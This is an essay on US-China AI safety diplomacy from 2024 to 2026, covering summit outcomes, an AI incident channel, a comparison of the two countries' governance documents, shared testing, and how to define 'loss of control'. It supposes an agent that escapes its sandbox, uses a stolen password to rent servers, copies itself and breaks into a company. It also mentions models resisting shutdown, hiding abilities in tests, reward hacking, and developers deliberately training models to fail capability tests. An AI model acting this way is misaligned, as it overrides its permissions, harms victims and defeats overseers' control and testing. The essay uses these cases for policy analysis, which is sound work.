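Official AI talks between the United States and China began badly in Geneva in May 2024, when the Chinese side protested against American technology restrictions. That November, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office.

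Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), much depended on whether the two sides could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. The outcome was mostly procedural. On 19 May the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides signed nothing on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on 17 May, promoted the visit as a source of deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

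In July the press reported that the first US-China AI talks under Trump would take place in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) said the talks would cover the risks of frontier models and the tensions of the AI race. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing that race. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries.

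The talks took place the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, alongside consultations on trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. Using the trade negotiators gave AI a regular place on the agenda but also made it easier for either side to trade a safety measure for a tariff concession.

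Xi's visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first concrete result. The state broadcaster CCTV published eight points of agreement. In the seventh, on AI, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The American account contained the same commitments in different words. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term. Its fact sheet therefore described an "SI Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese list used only the ordinary word for AI, 人工智能. An "SI incident" could therefore mean any AI accident, or it could mean none, since superintelligence in the usual sense doesn't exist yet. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,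 also noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo whether China was changing its position. The journalist said China had favoured broad, multilateral arrangements with ethical rules, while the new channel looked more like the American preference for warnings between particular parties. According to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States too, which Xinhua also reported, but he didn't say whose idea the new channel resembled.

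Bessent explained his hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's Chinese account, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI safety/security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone, and its paragraph on what both sides agreed mentions a general plan for the relationship but not AI. The account uses the Chinese term for superintelligence once, in Trump's list of fields for closer cooperation, which also includes farm products and energy.

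The Americans announced more. Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" and said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention that agreement. If Beijing used these talks mainly to impress foreigners, publicizing it would have been an easy way to do so. But Beijing could also disown a promise that only Washington has announced.

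Calls for AI safety do not come only from the West. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards in September and Trump resisted them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described much the same contrast in November. Xi was giving up fairly little, since a country that is slightly behind has less to lose from shared limits than the leader does.

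### What the documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares what Chinese and American institutions tell people at home. In April 2024 the team collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards, party decisions and company papers. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two team members then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and resolved their differences through discussion. The team left out international declarations, which reduces the problem of statements meant for foreigners.

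| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Fragile systems; bias; opaque models; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; attack testing; outside audits; licensing; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; trial schemes |

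The agreement is strongest on subjects that have little to do with human extinction, such as chatbot reliability. Unreliable answers are a nuisance to customers in both countries, and no government has a strategic reason to want a chatbot that gives them.

The moderate category includes some large differences. Both countries worry that AI could help someone make chemical weapons, but the state think tank CAICT first tested for hazardous chemicals under "content security", along with gambling and pornography. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused more on how much AI would add to what a person could already find on the internet. A model can pass the first kind of test by refusing to answer, but the second requires experts to measure what the model could teach someone who got past the refusal. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 standard, then removed the passage from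 a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about self-copying and escape from human control, but much more discussion in the United States.

The two sets of documents are not very alike. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, while nearly half of the Chinese passages came from companies. The study therefore partly compares a president's instructions with corporate white papers. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and the study recommends more work for IDAIS.

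Some of the findings are also out of date. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his vice president, JD Vance, said the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". China has since published three frameworks with increasingly detailed warnings about loss of control. A repeat of the study would probably find more concern about loss of control in Chinese official documents and less in American ones.

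In their collection of Chinese and American statements on extreme risks, Wasil and Durgin quote Fang Binxing, best known for helping build China's internet censorship system. In 2020 he wrote that an AI could bring disaster to humanity if it came to defend its own "right to survive".

Their examples also show that China and the United States both favoured international cooperation, though not obviously with each other. The Chinese government wanted an international institution within the United Nations framework, open-source technology and a share of the benefits for every country. An American bill proposed coalitions of "like-minded countries" that would protect their research and intellectual property.

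### Shared terms and shared tests

Defining terms is the least risky kind of cooperation because it reveals no secrets. Chinese specialists already know the Western essays and research papers well, so nobody has to begin by explaining what alignment means. The main obstacle is ambiguous vocabulary, especially *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Leaders can make the ambiguity worse. For example, after American and Chinese experts had spent years on their joint glossary, the White House used a new name for the whole field in a fact sheet.

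Methods for testing AI are the next easiest to share. Chinese researchers have adopted many Western questions about deception and shutdown, and Concordia AI already runs the same tests on Chinese and American models. Zhou Bowen's call for countries to recognise one another's test results also helps. The main obstacle is that Chinese tests mix these questions with political content, which no American laboratory would agree to score.

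Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that international standards bodies could discuss reliability, robustness and attack testing, which matter to any company that sells products abroad, while governments discuss dangerous capabilities. Work on the easier subjects would then not have to wait for agreement on the harder ones, and the standards bodies could leave politics out.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are hard to share safely. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains the questions that experts consider hardest, so it also shows which problems a weapon builder would need to solve. A developer who had the questions could also train a model to fail them on purpose. Delegations could exchange their scoring methods without sharing the questions.

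A shutdown test raises fewer such problems. Laboratories in both countries could run the same DeepSeek model, which anyone can download, through such a test and compare the results. If one laboratory found that the model resisted shutdown in 40% of cases and the other found 10%, they would learn that their methods differed before they had to rely on each other's figures.

### What counts as a "loss of control" incident?

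Exchanging incident reports is harder, because a government has to admit that something went wrong. Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing an agent, and the agent escapes its sandbox, rents servers in Singapore with a stolen password, copies itself there and starts breaking into an American company to get more computing power. Staff switch off the original within an hour. They find two copies but can't tell whether there was a third. Beijing would know whether to use the new channel, and what to report, only if the two delegations had already agreed on several definitions.

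Chinese official documents use "loss of control" for anything from an agent's everyday faults to the spread of weapons knowledge. If the reporting agreement simply translates "loss of control" as 失控, one side may report trivial faults while the other reports only catastrophes. It would be safer to define the event as a system acting beyond its permissions, where people tried to stop it and failed or can't confirm that they succeeded. Under that definition, the possible third copy would make this a reportable incident.

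The same behaviour inside a sealed test harms nobody, and the channel would soon be useless if every altered shutdown script required an alert. The delegations could report test results in a regular summary and save alerts for systems that reach a computer outside the developer's control.

An escaped AI model could have a developer in China, servers in Singapore and an American victim. If an American customer had downloaded the model and removed its guardrails, Washington might learn of the escape before Beijing did. The country where the operator is located should probably have to report the escape, and the developer's country should have to help identify copies.

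Investigators may need weeks to understand what happened, but the American company needs a warning within hours. That suggests sending a short first notice that assigns no blame, followed by a fuller report. It also means companies must tell their own government quickly, as Gong Ke's proposed law on incident reports would require.

The Americans need enough detail to recognise a copy of the agent, such as the server addresses and how the agent usually behaves. They don't need the model itself or an exact description of the flaw in the sandbox, which they could use against other Chinese laboratories.

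The delegations would also have to decide how to show that an incident was an accident. The agent would look like a Chinese cyberattack to Washington. A message saying that nobody ordered it could prevent retaliation, but a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. Beijing would have to support its message with computer logs or help in shutting down the servers.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a detonation. They could at least detect each other's missiles on radar, but outsiders can't tell whether a person gave an AI agent its orders.

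The example gives some support to the argument that countries can agree on narrow technical matters without agreeing about the risk of extinction. None of these definitions mentions extinction, and an official who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy still has reason to want a warning about rogue agents. But CAICT's experts, who don't rank loss of control highly, might see little reason to report a model that merely hid its abilities in a test. Someone who takes Bostrom's treacherous turn seriously would want that report more than almost any other, because it could be the only warning. A narrow agreement will therefore work best for accidents that have already happened, and may miss the most important warning signs of a catastrophe.

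### Could shared safety research help a rival?

Safety techniques are harder to share than incident reports because some of them also make AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Researchers developed it partly to align AI with what people want, and it then helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. Methods that reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task as intended, also make models more useful because they learn more of what their developers wanted.

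Other research, such as building better sandboxes or testing for resistance to shutdown, helps a rival much less because it adds little to what a model can do. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent unintended nuclear detonations while they were still competing. A lock that stops a stolen bomb from going off doesn't make the bomb more powerful, but few AI techniques separate safety from capability so clearly.

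An alignment technique can speed up a rival even if it doesn't make models more capable. If a Chinese company is holding back a model because the company can't control it, a better method of control would let the company release it. Someone who mainly fears an AI that nobody controls would count that as a success if the method worked, but it would be a disaster to someone who mainly fears an AI that obeys the Chinese government perfectly. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek engineer, has much the same fear about American companies. This disagreement is about who should have power, so better alignment research won't resolve it.

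Two of the subjects that Chinese and American documents both cover are riskier to cooperate on than they look. Both countries favor using AI to make AI safer, but a system that can find weaknesses in other models can also exploit them. Both also want to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Siddiqui and colleagues reasonably suggest cooperating against thieves who don't work for any state. But each country probably sees the other as the most likely thief, and helping a rival protect its weights also protects them from one's own spies.

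An official exchange might still add little danger, because researchers in both countries already publish much of their work. DeepSeek gives away whole models, and Chinese researchers read American safety papers as soon as they appear. The case for secrecy is strongest for unpublished methods that greatly improve a model's abilities. Reports of failures and test results can prevent an accident elsewhere and have little other use, so there is only a weak case for keeping them secret.

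### Would either side keep a bargain?

Limits on development are the hardest kind of cooperation because a government that secretly trains a model beyond an agreed limit might gain a decisive lead. By comparison, a government that hides an accident usually gains only some protection from embarrassment.

The dispute over Amodei's slowdown has also linked limits on AI to chip controls, which Washington tightened again just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. A limit on a particular ability, like the one Gao Wen supports, has better prospects than a general limit on the speed of AI development, but each side would still need to inspect the other's laboratories, and neither has offered to allow that.

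Some sceptics think Beijing would not negotiate on safety in good faith. They can point to July 2024, when China suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi warned about Taiwan before his sentence on AI. Beijing may also want safety talks mainly for status, since they present China as America's equal, or as a way to get chips.

These suspicions are plausible, and they resemble those of the Chinese commentators who think Washington wants talks because it is losing. But some agreements need less good faith than others. China has reason to send a truthful warning about a runaway agent, because it would want to avoid retaliation and might need help finding the agent's copies. Exchanging test methods also needs little trust, since each side can try the methods itself. Suspicion is a much better reason to refuse a limit on development that nobody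 can verify than to refuse either of these.

Optimists argue that Chinese scientists share the concern and that official documents now describe it in detail. This does help, since an official who wants joint research on shutdown can now quote what Xi said to Trump in Shenzhen. But trade and foreign policy officials have been running the talks, and the scientists who signed the IDAIS statements can only advise them. Xi's words are also broad enough to justify refusing foreign inspectors, since the security services could easily call the inspectors an *anquan* risk.

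Chinese openness to cooperation is of limited use unless Washington is open to it too. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels "uncertain" after the May summit, and American policy has since been inconsistent. Bessent wants to exchange testing methods, but in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. American officials who want joint tests may therefore do best to present them as a way to protect that lead from accidents.
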